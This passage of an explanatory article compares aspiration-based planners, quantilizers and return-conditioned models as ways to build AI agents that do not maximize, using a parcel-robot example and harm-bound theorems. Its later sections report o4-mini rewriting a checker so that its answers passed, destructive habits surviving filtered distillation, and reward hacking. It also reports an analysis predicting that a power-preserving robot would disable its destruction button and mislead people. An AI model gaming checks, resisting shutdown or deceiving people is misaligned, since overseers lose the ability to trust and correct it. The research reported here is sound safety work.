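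Step 1 could also use rescaling instead of moving the aspiration to the nearest end, but this makes the result more erratic. For example, suppose an agent wants one apple and has two days, on each of which it can buy at most one. With the original step, it gets exactly one apple. With rescaling, it tosses a coin each day, so it ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter.

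### The interval theorem

A household rarely needs exactly 2.5 apples on average, and a range such as 2 to 3 gives the planner more options. Heitzig extends the algorithm by giving each situation an aspiration interval. The algorithm then assigns each action the interval closest to the situation's that fits within the action's feasible range and is no wider than the situation's. The planner uses the midpoints of these intervals to choose its two actions and their probabilities.

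For the trip on foot, the action "walk" gets the interval from 3 to 4, with a midpoint of 3.5, and "stay" gets the single value 0. The probability of walking is 2.5 / 3.5 = 5/7. If the agent averages between 3 and 4 apples when it walks, its overall average is between 2.1 and 2.9, which is within the range the household asked for.

The *interval theorem* generalizes this. If the world model predicts the transition probabilities correctly and the aspiration interval lies within the feasible range at the start, the expected total falls within the aspiration interval.

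The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where there is nothing left to collect and the claim is trivial. Assume that it holds for every situation that can follow an action. Write low and high for the ends of a feasible range. By definition, an action's low is the average, over the situations *s*′ that may follow, of the immediate reward plus low(*s*′), and the same goes for high. Averages respect straight-line rescaling, so

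Σ P(*s*′) × [ reward + low(*s*′) + λ (high(*s*′) − low(*s*′)) ] = low(*a*) + λ (high(*a*) − low(*a*)).

The right-hand side is the action's own aspiration, so the planner meets that aspiration on average, whichever situation follows. When the aspiration is an interval, the same equation applies to each endpoint separately.

The planner then combines its two actions, setting their probabilities so that the midpoints of their intervals average to the midpoint of the situation's interval. Neither action's interval is wider than the situation's, so the mixture's interval lies within the situation's. The claim therefore holds for this situation as well, and repeating the argument extends it back to the start of the episode.

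The proof doesn't depend on which two actions the planner picks, so designers can add, change or remove criteria without losing the guarantee on the average. But the theorem also holds for a planner with foolish criteria or none.

The upper end of the interval matters too. If it equals the highest achievable total, the goal becomes "at least this much". *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas's forum post on the internship, quotes Stuart Armstrong's warning that an agent with such a goal, if it can modify itself, can easily reach it by becoming a maximizer. If the interval ended below the highest achievable total, a maximizer would overshoot it.

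In the comments on the same post, a reader asks whether a powerful agent might go to unreasonable lengths to make sure it gets its apples. Heitzig replies that the agent aims only to get the target number on average over many trials, not to make that exact number likely. This is right for the current algorithm. But a planner that also strictly minimized the variance would have an incentive to go to any length for certainty, which is one reason to apply such criteria gently.

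### Several measures at once

Most errands involve more than one quantity. Dima and colleagues generalize the method to any number *d* of measures, none of which the agent maximizes. The aspiration becomes a convex set, a region without dents or holes. For "buy ten oranges or apples in total and pay at most one euro apiece", the set contains all combinations of oranges *o*, apples *a* and cost *c* with *o* + *a* = 10 and *c* ≤ 10. The set defines which trade-offs are permitted, so nobody has to convert fruit and money into a single score.

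The totals that the agent can reach form an interval when there is one measure, and a solid that may have a huge number of corners when there are several. Dima and colleagues replace this solid with a *simplex*, the simplest solid for *d* measures, which has *d* + 1 corners. It is a triangle for two measures and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the set of expected totals achieved by one *reference policy*. The minimizing and maximizing policies can serve as the two reference policies when there is a single measure.

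In each situation, the planner first picks one candidate from all available actions, by any procedure the designers like. It then picks another candidate for each corner of the simplex, from the actions that lead roughly towards that corner. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set into the region that the action can reach, shrinking the set if necessary. Finally, it solves a linear program to assign each candidate a probability, making the first candidate's probability as high as possible while keeping the resulting mixture within the aspiration set.

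With one measure, this means mixing the free candidate with just enough of an action that misses the target in the opposite direction. If the parcel robot's free candidate is the paved path, which has the right expected return, the robot takes it every time. If the free candidate is the double load and the robot offsets it by sometimes giving up early, it can take the double load only a third of the time. A criterion's influence on what the agent does therefore depends on how far the expected return of its preferred action is from the target.

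Smaller aspiration sets allow the free candidate a higher probability now but leave a narrower range of acceptable behaviour for later steps. Dima and colleagues let designers control this trade-off with a schedule that shrinks the sets as the episode goes on.

The planner needs reference policies that make the simplex contain at least one point of the aspiration set. It chooses a point to enclose, picks a random direction, and works backwards through the world model to find a policy whose totals lie roughly in that direction from the point. Until the corners surround the point, it keeps looking for another corner that is, on average, on the opposite side from the existing ones.

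Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search takes, so they ran it on randomly generated environments. Each had two actions and two possible outcomes per step, which makes the search hard by leaving it few policies to choose from. The number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures. Even if the corners lay in random directions, the expected number of rounds would be 2*d* + 1 for *d* measures, or 21 for ten.

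Each round takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, which are combinations of situation, action and next situation. During the episode, the time per decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is itself a simplex, at most with the fourth power of *d*. Doubling the number of measures could therefore multiply that time by 16. This amount of computation is modest for a small simulated world. A real household has too many transitions to list, so the planner would have to estimate the corners by reinforcement learning, and its results would no longer be exact.

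### Penalties and softmin choice

When the planner picks its candidates, the designers can give each action a penalty and use a *softmin choice*, in which

probability of an action ∝ exp(−β × penalty).

The penalty can be a weighted sum of several criteria. SatisfIA's code offers criteria such as the variance of the total, the divergence from a reference policy and the agent's remaining power over the total, and users can supply their own penalties. The planner ignores the penalty when the parameter β is zero and concentrates on the action with the lowest penalty as β grows.

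The parcel robot makes only one choice in the whole task. Routes A to D are on target, so each can serve as the lower or the upper candidate. E can only be the lower candidate, and F only the upper. If the planner picks E and F, the robot sometimes gives up early and sometimes carries a double load. If it picks A and F, the formula gives F a probability of (10 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0, so the robot takes the paved path.

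Suppose the owners first filter out any policy with a high variance. The paved path, the flower bed and the cellar each have a variance of 0, so they remain. The gamble has a variance of 100 and the mixture of E and F has a variance of 50, so both are removed. The planner must look at the spread of the actual returns, because a simpler check that compares only averages would let the gamble through.

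Next, the owners add a penalty for predicted impact. Leaving the cellar out for now, suppose the world model predicts an impact of 0.2 for the paved path and 1.0 for the flower bed. With β = 3, the weights are exp(−0.6) = 0.549 for the path and exp(−3) = 0.050 for the flower bed, so the robot crosses the flower bed on 0.050 / 0.599, or about 8 per cent, of its runs. Conditioning on the log gave 25 per cent, and a uniform choice between the two routes would give 50. In this example, the planner crosses the flower bed less often than conditioning on the log does for any β above about 1.4.

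Heitzig argues against choosing a large β, even though with β = 10 the robot would cross the flower bed only about three times in 10,000 runs, because designers will probably forget some aspect of safety. Their combined penalty is then misspecified too, and an agent that strictly minimizes it recreates the problem of optimizing a misspecified objective. Dima and colleagues add that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

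This is slightly at odds with the argument that unsafe solutions may not be scarce. The two are compatible if randomness protects against harm that is rare among the adequate actions and that the criteria miss, while the criteria themselves have to deal with common harm.

A softmin choice still depends partly on how many options there are. With β = 3, the paved path is 11 times as likely as any one route with an impact of 1.0. If 11 separate routes cross flower beds, the robot tramples flowers on half its runs, and if there are 100, it does so on nine runs in ten. Heitzig's objection to uniform choice therefore applies in a weaker form to his own softmin rule. Even with only one such route, an 8 per cent chance of trampling a bed on each run means a 58 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

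A filter works better when there are many high-penalty actions. Heitzig suggests that the planner could keep only the actions whose penalty lies in the lowest tenth of the range, then apply a softmin choice with another criterion to the rest. For the robot, the cut-off is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the filter removes every flower-bed route, whether there is one or 100. However, the owners must trust the impact measure completely at that stage, which the softmin choice was meant to avoid.

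### What the experiments show so far

Dumas's 2023 experiments came before the project turned to planning. The agents had no world model and learned by trial and error, using neural networks to estimate the value of each action. Dumas tested them on a repeated choice between slot-machine arms, on a boat race in a small grid, and on an empty room with a goal square in one corner.

The simplest agent used the same λ at every step, where 0 minimizes the return and 1 maximizes it. Its average return rose in a straight line with λ on the slot machines but followed a curve in the boat race. In one constructed example the average return is 20λ², so setting λ to 0.5 gives an average of 5 rather than 10, the midpoint between the minimum and maximum. Designers therefore can't set a target return by choosing λ.

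Dumas then added the rescaling of aspirations, which made learning unstable. An ordinary maximizing agent only has to identify the best action, but rescaling requires the actions' actual values. The networks estimated these badly at first, starting too low on the slot machines. In a version Dumas modified to correct for this, the agent maximized at the beginning of each episode, overshot its target, and later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end. Plain subtraction of rewards came closer to the targets than rescaling did, although rescaling has a proof and subtraction has no general guarantee.

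In another version, Dumas trained the upper and lower bounds separately. After 100,000 steps the two bounding policies had settled, but the value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling matched subtraction on the slot machines and in the boat race but still did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspects that the low-scoring policy spent its training in one corner while the high-scoring one headed for the goal, so that each had little training on the situations the other visited.

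Heitzig switched to planning because problems like these came from the learning methods and obscured the decision rule he wanted to study. Dima and colleagues later mention preliminary experiments suggesting that learning can work for a single measure, but give no figures.

All these experiments measure whether an agent hits its target or how long a search takes, and none compares the harm that different selection rules cause. The SatisfIA team planned to test its safety criteria in simulated grids, and Heitzig announced a post on suitable test environments. As of January 2026, the project's series, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, had five posts, and that one was not among them. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) does present suitable tests, which are grid-based benchmarks for agents with several bounded goals. But as of 2026 there appears to be no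 published experiment in which an aspiration-based planner behaves more safely than a maximizer or a return-conditioned model.

In a newer paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design a robot that has no target return and softly maximizes a measure of human power, based on how many different goals people can attain. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes the same approach. Even soft maximization is a considerable change, because SatisfIA started from the principle that an agent must not maximize any function of the state of the world. The 2026 paper is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave the experiments to a companion paper.

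Heitzig and Potham's analysis illustrates the advantage of a rule that people can read. They derive from the formulas alone that the robot would usually allow people to pause it but would probably disable a button that destroys it. They also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs help them attain their goals. Designers can find such behaviour before anyone builds the robot and decide whether to change the objective.

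## What each rule can guarantee when its assumptions hold

No experiment has compared how much harm the two rules cause, but theorems exist about both. The fairest way to compare them is to assume ideal conditions for each. For data-based selection, this means that the log comes from people whose behaviour the owners trust and that the network has learned it perfectly. For the planner, it means that every probability in the world model is correct.

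### A bound on harms that nobody listed

Let *c* be any measure of harm that is never negative, such as the number of flower beds a run tramples. Call an episode a hit if it met the target and a miss if it didn't. The hits make up a share *q* of the log, so

average *c* in the log = *q* × (average *c* among hits) + (1 − *q*) × (average *c* among misses).

The misses can't contribute less than zero. Dropping their term and dividing by *q* gives

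average *c* among hits ≤ (average *c* in the log) / *q*.

In the robot's log, the average damage is 0.1 per run and 40% of runs returned exactly 10, so the average damage on those runs can be at most 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. It is exactly 0.25, because all the recorded damage happened on runs that returned 10. If half the damage had happened on runs where the robot gave up early, the average would have been 0.125.

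The proof works for any *c*, including one that measures a harm nobody has thought of. Suppose the robot sometimes frightens hedgehogs, and the owners don't know that hedgehogs live in the garden. Conditioning on a return of 10 still multiplies the average number of frights by at most 2.5. The owners can't calculate the maximum average, because they never counted the frights in the log. But if the people in the log rarely frightened hedgehogs, the robot won't frighten them often.

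The bound is useful only if the target is more common than the harm. If an accident happens on 10 per cent of logged runs, the bound allows accidents on up to 25 per cent of hits when *q* is 0.4, and on all of them when *q* is 0.1 or less.

No policy that always returns 10 by recorded routes can guarantee a smaller factor than 1/*q*. The recorded routes that return 10 make up 40 per cent of the log, and the policy has to spread all its probability over them, so at least one becomes at least 2.5 times as common as in the log. If that route causes an unknown harm that no other route causes, the harm grows by the same factor. "Always A" makes the paved path 3.3 times as common, so if the hedgehogs live beside the path, it frightens more of them than the conditioned policy does. It looks safer than the conditioned policy because trampled flowers are the only damage anyone knows about.

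### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proved the original bound in a 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected utility and picks from the top fraction *q*. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, the expected cost of picking from the top 10 per cent is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1 per cent.

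The proof does not use the ranking. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that it requires only that no action become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the demonstrations. Keeping only the episodes that met a target limits the probability of whole episodes in the same way, so Marks describes conditioning on a top percentile of returns as a way to build a quantilizer.

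MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. This plan might score highly under a badly specified objective. But if the plan is very rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if nobody wrote a rule against it.

The bound can fail if *c* is sometimes negative. Suppose each double load counts as a damage of −1 because it saves a van trip that would have done a damage of 1 to a neighbour's garden. The log contains 100 double loads and 100 flower-bed runs, and its net damage averages zero. Conditioning on exactly 10 drops the double loads but keeps the flower-bed runs, which raises the average net damage to 0.25. Dividing the original average of zero by *q* would have predicted no net damage. This is one way to understand Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when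 ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

Carey extends the theorem to cover such cases. If the unmeasured benefits of an action are worth at most *b*, then

average net harm ≤ (average net harm in the demonstrations + *b*) / *q* − *b*.

With *b* = 1, the robot's limit is 1 / 0.4 − 1 = 1.5, well above the actual 0.25. If neither benefits nor harms have a limit, only plain imitation of the demonstrations still has a guarantee. A commenter on Jermyn's post writes that the guarantee requires an upper limit on each action's hidden harm, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. Carey's theorem instead requires a limit on hidden benefits and a known limit on the average harm in the demonstrations. The commenter's concern also applies to that average, because a disaster too rare to appear in a log can still be severe enough to dominate it.

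Taylor identified repetition as another weakness of quantilizers, and it also affects a robot that conditions each run separately. Suppose the flowers survive one or two crossings but die after three in a row. If the logged runs were independent, the probability that any given three consecutive runs all crossed the bed is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. For the conditioned robot it is 0.25³, or one in 64, about 16 times as high. The factor of 2.5 holds over many runs only for harm that adds up run by run.

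Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the reward-maximizing agent leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring demonstrations beat the maximizer on all three tasks. But only in the hopping task did a quantilizer do substantially better than plain imitation, and in pinball, the one task where the theorem applies, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't guarantee an improvement on imitation. The theorem also covers exact quantilizers, and Carey's networks were approximate.

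### Where chance breaks the bound

The harm bound describes recorded episodes that met the target, whereas the owners care about what the robot does when it runs. To connect the two, take one episode and divide its probability under the conditioned policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. The environment's own probabilities appear in both and cancel. By the selection rule, what remains is

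[P(target | *s*₁, *a*₁) / P(target | *s*₁)] × [P(target | *s*₂, *a*₂) / P(target | *s*₂)] × …

with one factor for each step.

Suppose that taking a given action in a given situation always leads to the same reward and next situation. The probability of success after taking *a*₁ in *s*₁ is then the probability of success from *s*₂, so the first numerator cancels the second denominator. The same cancellation at every later step leaves only the last numerator, which is 1 for an episode that meets the target, and the first denominator, which is *q*. For example, if the recorded agents succeeded 40 per cent of the time from the start and 80 per cent of the time from the next situation, a two-step success has the ratio 0.8/0.4 × 1/0.8 = 2.5. The running agent therefore produces every successful episode exactly 1/*q* times as often as the behaviour policy did and produces no unsuccessful ones,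 so the harm bound carries over in full.

This requires all episodes to start in the same situation, because a random start is also a form of chance. The description of a situation must include the reward collected so far. Russo points out that if the log mixes several operators, the description may also have to include the whole history, because past actions are evidence of which operator is acting. Russo's example of an environment without chance is a language model writing an answer, where each action adds a piece of text and nothing else changes.

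The bound can fail badly when random events occur between actions. Suppose the robot's path leads through a gate that is open nine times in ten. The recorded operators always delivered the parcel when the gate was open. When it was shut, they turned back 99 times in 100, and once in 100 they drove through the greenhouse, causing damage of 10, and delivered the parcel. The target frequency is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and the average damage is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01. Dividing the average damage by the target frequency gives a bound of about 0.011.

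The conditioned robot also finds the gate shut on one run in ten. When it does, the only recorded action that reached the target is driving through the greenhouse, so the robot always does this. Its average damage is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is 100 times the log's average and 90 times the supposed bound. This happens even though the log is accurate and the robot has learned it perfectly, because conditioning on success removes the runs in which the operators rightly gave up. Owners can prevent this by lowering the target when the gate is shut, provided they foresee the problem.

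The broken cancellation also shows how large the error can be. Whenever chance acts between two actions, the factor 1/*q* gets multiplied by

(probability of success before chance acts) / (probability of success afterwards).

At the shut gate the ratio is 0.901 / 0.01, or about 90. The ratio is below 1 after good luck and above 1 after bad luck, and over a long episode the ratios from several pieces of bad luck multiply. The robot then puts much more weight on rare rescue actions than the people it learned from did.

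With only a single choice, the harm bound still holds when outcomes depend on chance, because the one remaining factor can't exceed 1/*q*. The policy can still miss the target return, however, because, as Russo explains, it imitates the actions that preceded success but can't recreate the luck. A robot that conditions on a return of at least 10 gambles on 17 per cent of its runs, and half of those gambles fail. It therefore reaches the target on 92 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent in the log.

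### What the planner's theorem covers

Chance doesn't weaken the planner's guarantee. The interval theorem covers random environments as well as predictable ones.

But the theorem limits only the quantities in the goal. A robot that wrecks the cellar by going through it on every run still satisfies the theorem, because its expected return is exactly 10.

Adding damage as a criterion makes the robot less likely to go into the cellar but doesn't limit how often it does. Dima and colleagues therefore present their safety criteria as heuristics.

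A penalty has no effect when only one mixture of routes meets the target. Suppose only routes E and F are open, and a robot that gives up early now throws the parcel into a pond. To average 10, it must take E two-thirds of the time and F one-third. No penalty for polluting the pond, however large, changes these proportions, because no other mixture averages 10.

### Limits on bad events

Designers can get a guaranteed bound on a harm by including a limit on it in the goal. Dima and colleagues do this with measures that add 1 if the episode ends in a listed event and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total of such a measure is the probability of the event, so the planner can guarantee a limit on that probability because it already guarantees limits on expected totals.

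In its general form, the goal requires each desirable event to have a probability of at least α and each undesirable event a probability of at most β. The events may overlap or depend on one another, but at least one policy must be able to meet all the limits at once. Designers can limit the expected amount of damage instead of the probability that any damage occurs.

The parcel robot's owners could ask for an average return of 10 and at most a 5 per cent chance of trampled flowers. They could also set the limit to zero, since the paved path meets both demands. The same 5 per cent limit on polluting the pond would make that task infeasible, because a robot that gives up on at most one run in 20 averages at least 19.25. The planner would detect this before the first run, whereas with only a penalty the robot would start throwing parcels into the pond.

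A limit applies to one episode, so the risk still accumulates over many episodes. The designers also have to choose the limit well. Heitzig and colleagues imagine an apple-shopping task that requires the 5 per cent quantile of the number of surviving humans to be at least 8 billion, which means the probability that fewer survive must be at most 5 per cent. The planner could enforce that limit if its world model covered such outcomes, but 5 per cent is far too high a risk to take to buy apples.

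### Listed and unlisted harms compared

If the owners list a harm and the world model predicts it, a limit in the goal gives a stronger guarantee than training on the log. The limit can keep the robot off the flower bed altogether, while the robot trained on the log crosses it on 25 per cent of runs. The owners also know the limit in advance, whereas training on the log guarantees only that the harm stays within a multiple of the harm in the log.

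The comparison changes if the explicit criteria omit damage to flowers. Suppose the owners filter out high variance and give the planner an impact measure that detects damage to the cellar but not to flower beds. If the planner excludes the cellar, the paved path and the flower bed tie, so a softmin choice takes each on 50 per cent of runs, whatever β is. The robot then crosses the flower bed twice as often as under data-based selection.

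This advantage depends on the log. If it contained 100 runs on the paved path and 300 across the flower bed, the robot would cross the bed on 75 per cent of runs under data-based selection and still on 50 per cent with the planner. The harm bound would hold, since the log's average damage would be 0.3 and 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. But the bound only limits how much worse than the log the robot can be, so it offers little protection when the log itself is bad.

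The planner's 50 per cent, however, is not a bound, and it rises with each flower-bed route added to the list of options. If the impact measure misses the cellar too, the planner divides its runs equally among A, B and D, and the average damage is 11/3, or about 3.7. If wrecking the cellar did 1,000 damage instead of 10, the average would be about 334. Data-based selection would be unaffected, because the log contains no cellar runs. Carey states the general result that a strategy can perform arbitrarily badly if it gives any probability to an action that never occurs in the demonstrations, however good the demonstrations are.

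| | Data-based selection | Planner with harm as a ranking criterion | Planner with a limit on harm in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on harm | 1/*q* times the log's average | None | The chosen limit |
| Must someone name the harm? | No | Yes, and there is still no bound | Yes |
| Return | On target in every run | Average within the chosen range | Average within the chosen range |
| What must be true | Trusted source, perfect learning, no chance between actions | Correct world model, feasible goal | Correct world model that includes the harm, feasible goal |

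## Whether the data, and the model of them, can be trusted

The harm bound assumes that the log can be trusted and that the network has learned it perfectly. This is reasonable only if the target return occurs often enough in the log for a network to learn how to reach it. The recorded agents must also have reached it through their actions rather than by luck, and those runs must have been safe. Finally, the network must not add behaviour of its own.

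### How often the target occurs

If the environment is deterministic and the log is unlimited, any target return that appears in the log can be used, because the selection rule reproduces it on every run. In practice, environments involve some chance and logs are finite, and both problems get worse as the target gets rarer.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Suppose that an episode has *H* steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and that an action has something other than its usual outcome with probability at most ε. Let α be the share of logged episodes that achieve the requested return. If the program subtracts each reward from the target as it comes in, the average return of a perfectly trained model falls short of the request by at most

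ε (1/α + 2) *H*².

In an episode of ten steps where one action in 1,000 has an unusual outcome, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 4.5 × 100 = 0.45, out of a possible total of 10, if 40 per cent of the log meets the request. If only 1 per cent meets it, the limit is 10.2, which is more than the possible total, so it is useless. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct examples in which the shortfall is as large as the limit, up to a constant factor.

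A finite log adds another source of error. Training minimizes the network's average error over all the returns in the log, so a network can do well on average and badly on a requested return that is rare in the log. The bound for this case also divides by α, and the part that depends on the size of the log shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes.

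Some targets are so rare that no realistic log contains them. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, only the recorded agents' choices are random. In the best branch, the right action gives a reward of 1, but the agents choose it only one time in ten. In a task of *H* steps, a return above *H*/2 then takes about 10^(*H*/2) episodes to appear in the log, or ten billion episodes when the task has 20 steps. A method that evaluates single steps only needs each step to appear somewhere in the log, because it can join good parts of different episodes. A return-conditioned model can't do this in general, even with unlimited data.

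Owners who have recorded the damage can also request a low value for it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take both a return and a cost as input. If the parcel robot's owners request a return of 10 with no damage, only the paved path qualifies, so the exact selection rule would keep the robot off the flower bed altogether.

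Requesting a cost as well as a return lowers coverage. The bound has the same form as before, up to a constant, but α is now the share of episodes with both the requested return and the requested cost. In the robot's log that share is 30 per cent, compared with 40 for the return alone. If the log held 100 runs on the path and 300 across the flower bed, the share would be 10 per cent. The request is therefore least reliable in logs with few safe successes, where owners need it most. Bai and colleagues report that models with this plain double request break cost limits when the log contains few low-cost runs. Their remedy gives safe, high-return episodes more weight in training and adds a penalty for predicted cost, which is already a step towards explicit criteria.

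As printed, the theorem's inequality for cost limits how far the average cost can fall below the request, but owners worry about it rising above. The theorem doesn't state a matching upper limit, though one seems likely because the exact rule produces the requested pair every time when nothing is random.

### Models that miss the request

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that Decision Transformer's returns followed the target closely. But Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, found that it hits the target only where the training data has many episodes with similar returns. It does badly where such episodes are few and when the target is above the best recorded return.

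Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured how far the achieved returns were from the requested ones. They used nine logs of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, requested returns ranging from low to high, and ran 30 episodes for each request. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, Decision Transformer's typical error was 21 points. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, Decision Transformer and several related models behaved almost the same whatever return the researchers requested.

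Two newer models that also learn from estimates of each action's value had larger errors, 33 and 34 points, although they scored higher than Decision Transformer when asked for as much as possible. According to Yang and Zhang, such training often pushes a model towards the highest-value actions regardless of the request. An owner who asks one of these models for a moderate return may get something close to a maximizer. Yang and Zhang instead penalize their own model during training whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, and this cut the error to 9 points.

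Pei and colleagues correct the model when it runs. Their model, Doctor, proposes actions for several returns near the target and takes the one whose estimated value is closest to the target. In a maze where the reward increases as the agent gets closer to a goal, requests for returns of 10, 40 and 80 produced 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The returns were in the right order, but the agent overshot the lowest request by almost 28, which is a problem for anyone who chose a modest target as a safety measure.

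They also tested Doctor on simulated medical treatment, where an aggressive therapy can help more but causes more adverse events. They requested 40 and then 80 per cent of the best return in the log. Decision Transformer hardly responded to the change. Compared with plain imitation, Doctor had 52 per cent fewer adverse events and 22 per cent better returns at the lower request, and 40 per cent fewer adverse events and 65 per cent better returns at the higher one. In this simulation, requesting a lower return made the treatment safer, but only with a model that responded to the request.

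A missed target isn't necessarily dangerous. A parcel robot that ignored the requested return and imitated the log would achieve a return of 10 on only 40 per cent of its runs, but its average damage would be 0.1, compared with 0.25 under exact conditioning. Overshooting is the greater concern, because the model then imitates episodes the owners didn't mean to request.

### Lucky episodes

Suppose the owners ask the robot for a return of 20. The log contains 100 double loads, which always return 20, and 200 gambles, of which 100 returned 20. Half the recorded successes are gambles, so the conditioned robot gambles on half its runs, loses half of those gambles and reaches 20 only 75 per cent of the time. It would reach 20 every time if it always carried a double load. More data wouldn't help, because the log is already accurate about how often each route preceded a return of 20. Brandfonbrener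 and colleagues give a starker case, in which one action always returns 0.99 and the other returns 1 with 1 per cent probability and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 1 always picks the second action.

### Harmful habits among the successes

Conditioning increases the share of any habit that helps agents reach the target, whether or not the habit is harmful. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show how such a habit can get into training data unintentionally. They gave OpenAI's model o4-mini arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine numbers to make a given total. The model could edit both the file that held the puzzle and the program that checked its answer. As is common practice, they kept only the attempts that passed the check, which were 15,599 of about 16,000. About 1.2 per cent of these were cheats, including some in which o4-mini had rewritten the check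 so that it always passed.

Nearly every attempt passed, so keeping only the successes barely changed the proportion of cheats. But o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution. If it never solved a puzzle honestly, every passing attempt at that puzzle is a cheat, and a model that learns from the successes has only cheats to imitate. The robot at the shut gate was in the same position.

Several recent experiments suggest that deleting harmful episodes from the training data doesn't always prevent the harmful behavior, even when people can recognize the harm and so find the examples.

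In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a "teacher" model to delete files and accounts when gentler options were available. The teacher then produced 400 episodes on harmless tasks such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers removed every episode that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, such as "remov" or "wipe", and trained a "student" model on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in a simulated system where its commands took effect.

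| Model | Episodes that ended in irreversible destruction |
|---|---|
| Original model, without this training | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 33.9% |

The middle row controls for the effect of training on another model's short, blunt plans, so the gap between it and the last row seems to come from the habit itself. The effect varies widely in size. In a simpler test, where the models only named their first action, three students that differed only in random seed chose destruction on 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

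Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what in the data passed on the habit. A second language model, used as an auditor, found only one suspicious episode among 1,200, and removing it didn't reduce the effect. The filter discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's episodes, so the pattern of what was missing may have contained information that no single remaining episode did. However, the habit also passed between larger models, where the filter kept most of the data. It's also possible that nothing identifiable in the data passed it on. Training on a teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share habits that don't appear in the text.

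In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues describe a case where part of the carrier is visible. They had GPT-4o-mini solve programming tasks under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They kept 146 honest solutions, with the reasoning that led to them, and trained models on these without that prompt. Afterwards GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1, which had cheated a lot from the start, cheated less. Half of the retained reasoning mentioned a test case, and about a third expressed an intention to pass the tests, so the models may have learned to think about the tests even though every final answer was honest. Training on the answers alone would help settle this, and Azarbal agrees the experiment would be valuable.

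Data that pass screening can still produce a misaligned model, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) and other work found. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model trained only on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, yet its preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when its teacher liked them. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a student that trained only on an unsafe teacher's safe answers and then gave an unsafe answer to a question about laboratory safety. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that tracing a trait to individual training examples isn't a reliable way to filter it out either.

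How far this matters for a parcel robot is uncertain. Language models produced the training data in these experiments, and the evidence is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Dang and colleagues saw a weaker effect between two model families, and none in one of the three students. These results show that owners who train on another model's episodes should test that model's behaviour as well as read its output, but they don't show that a log of human deliveries would pass on a hidden habit to a small network trained from scratch.

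They also show a limit of the selection rule. No retained episode in Dang and colleagues' data used a destructive tool, so the rule would give such tools a probability of zero on the tasks in the log. The students used these tools on other tasks, which the rule does not cover. A network's behavior on those tasks depends on how it generalizes.

### Why an imitator invents behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a careful imitator has to allow for actions its demonstrators would never take. Someone who has watched a courier for a year, but never during a flood, can't be certain what the courier would do in one. A careful forecast therefore gives some probability to many actions, including ones the courier would refuse to take. This does little harm if the agent samples from the forecast, since each odd action is unlikely. It becomes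 a problem when an optimizer searches the forecast for an odd action that earns a high reward.

Designers often try to control such an optimizer by limiting the KL divergence from the optimizer to the imitator. Training the imitator makes the divergence from the demonstrators to the imitator small. But neither step controls the divergence from the optimizer to the demonstrators.

Suppose the parcel robot's network has learned the log almost perfectly but gives the cellar, which never appears in the log, a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence from the log to the network is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, so the network appears to fit the log very well. A robot that always goes through the cellar diverges from the network by ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats would permit this, although the robot's divergence from the actual log is infinite.

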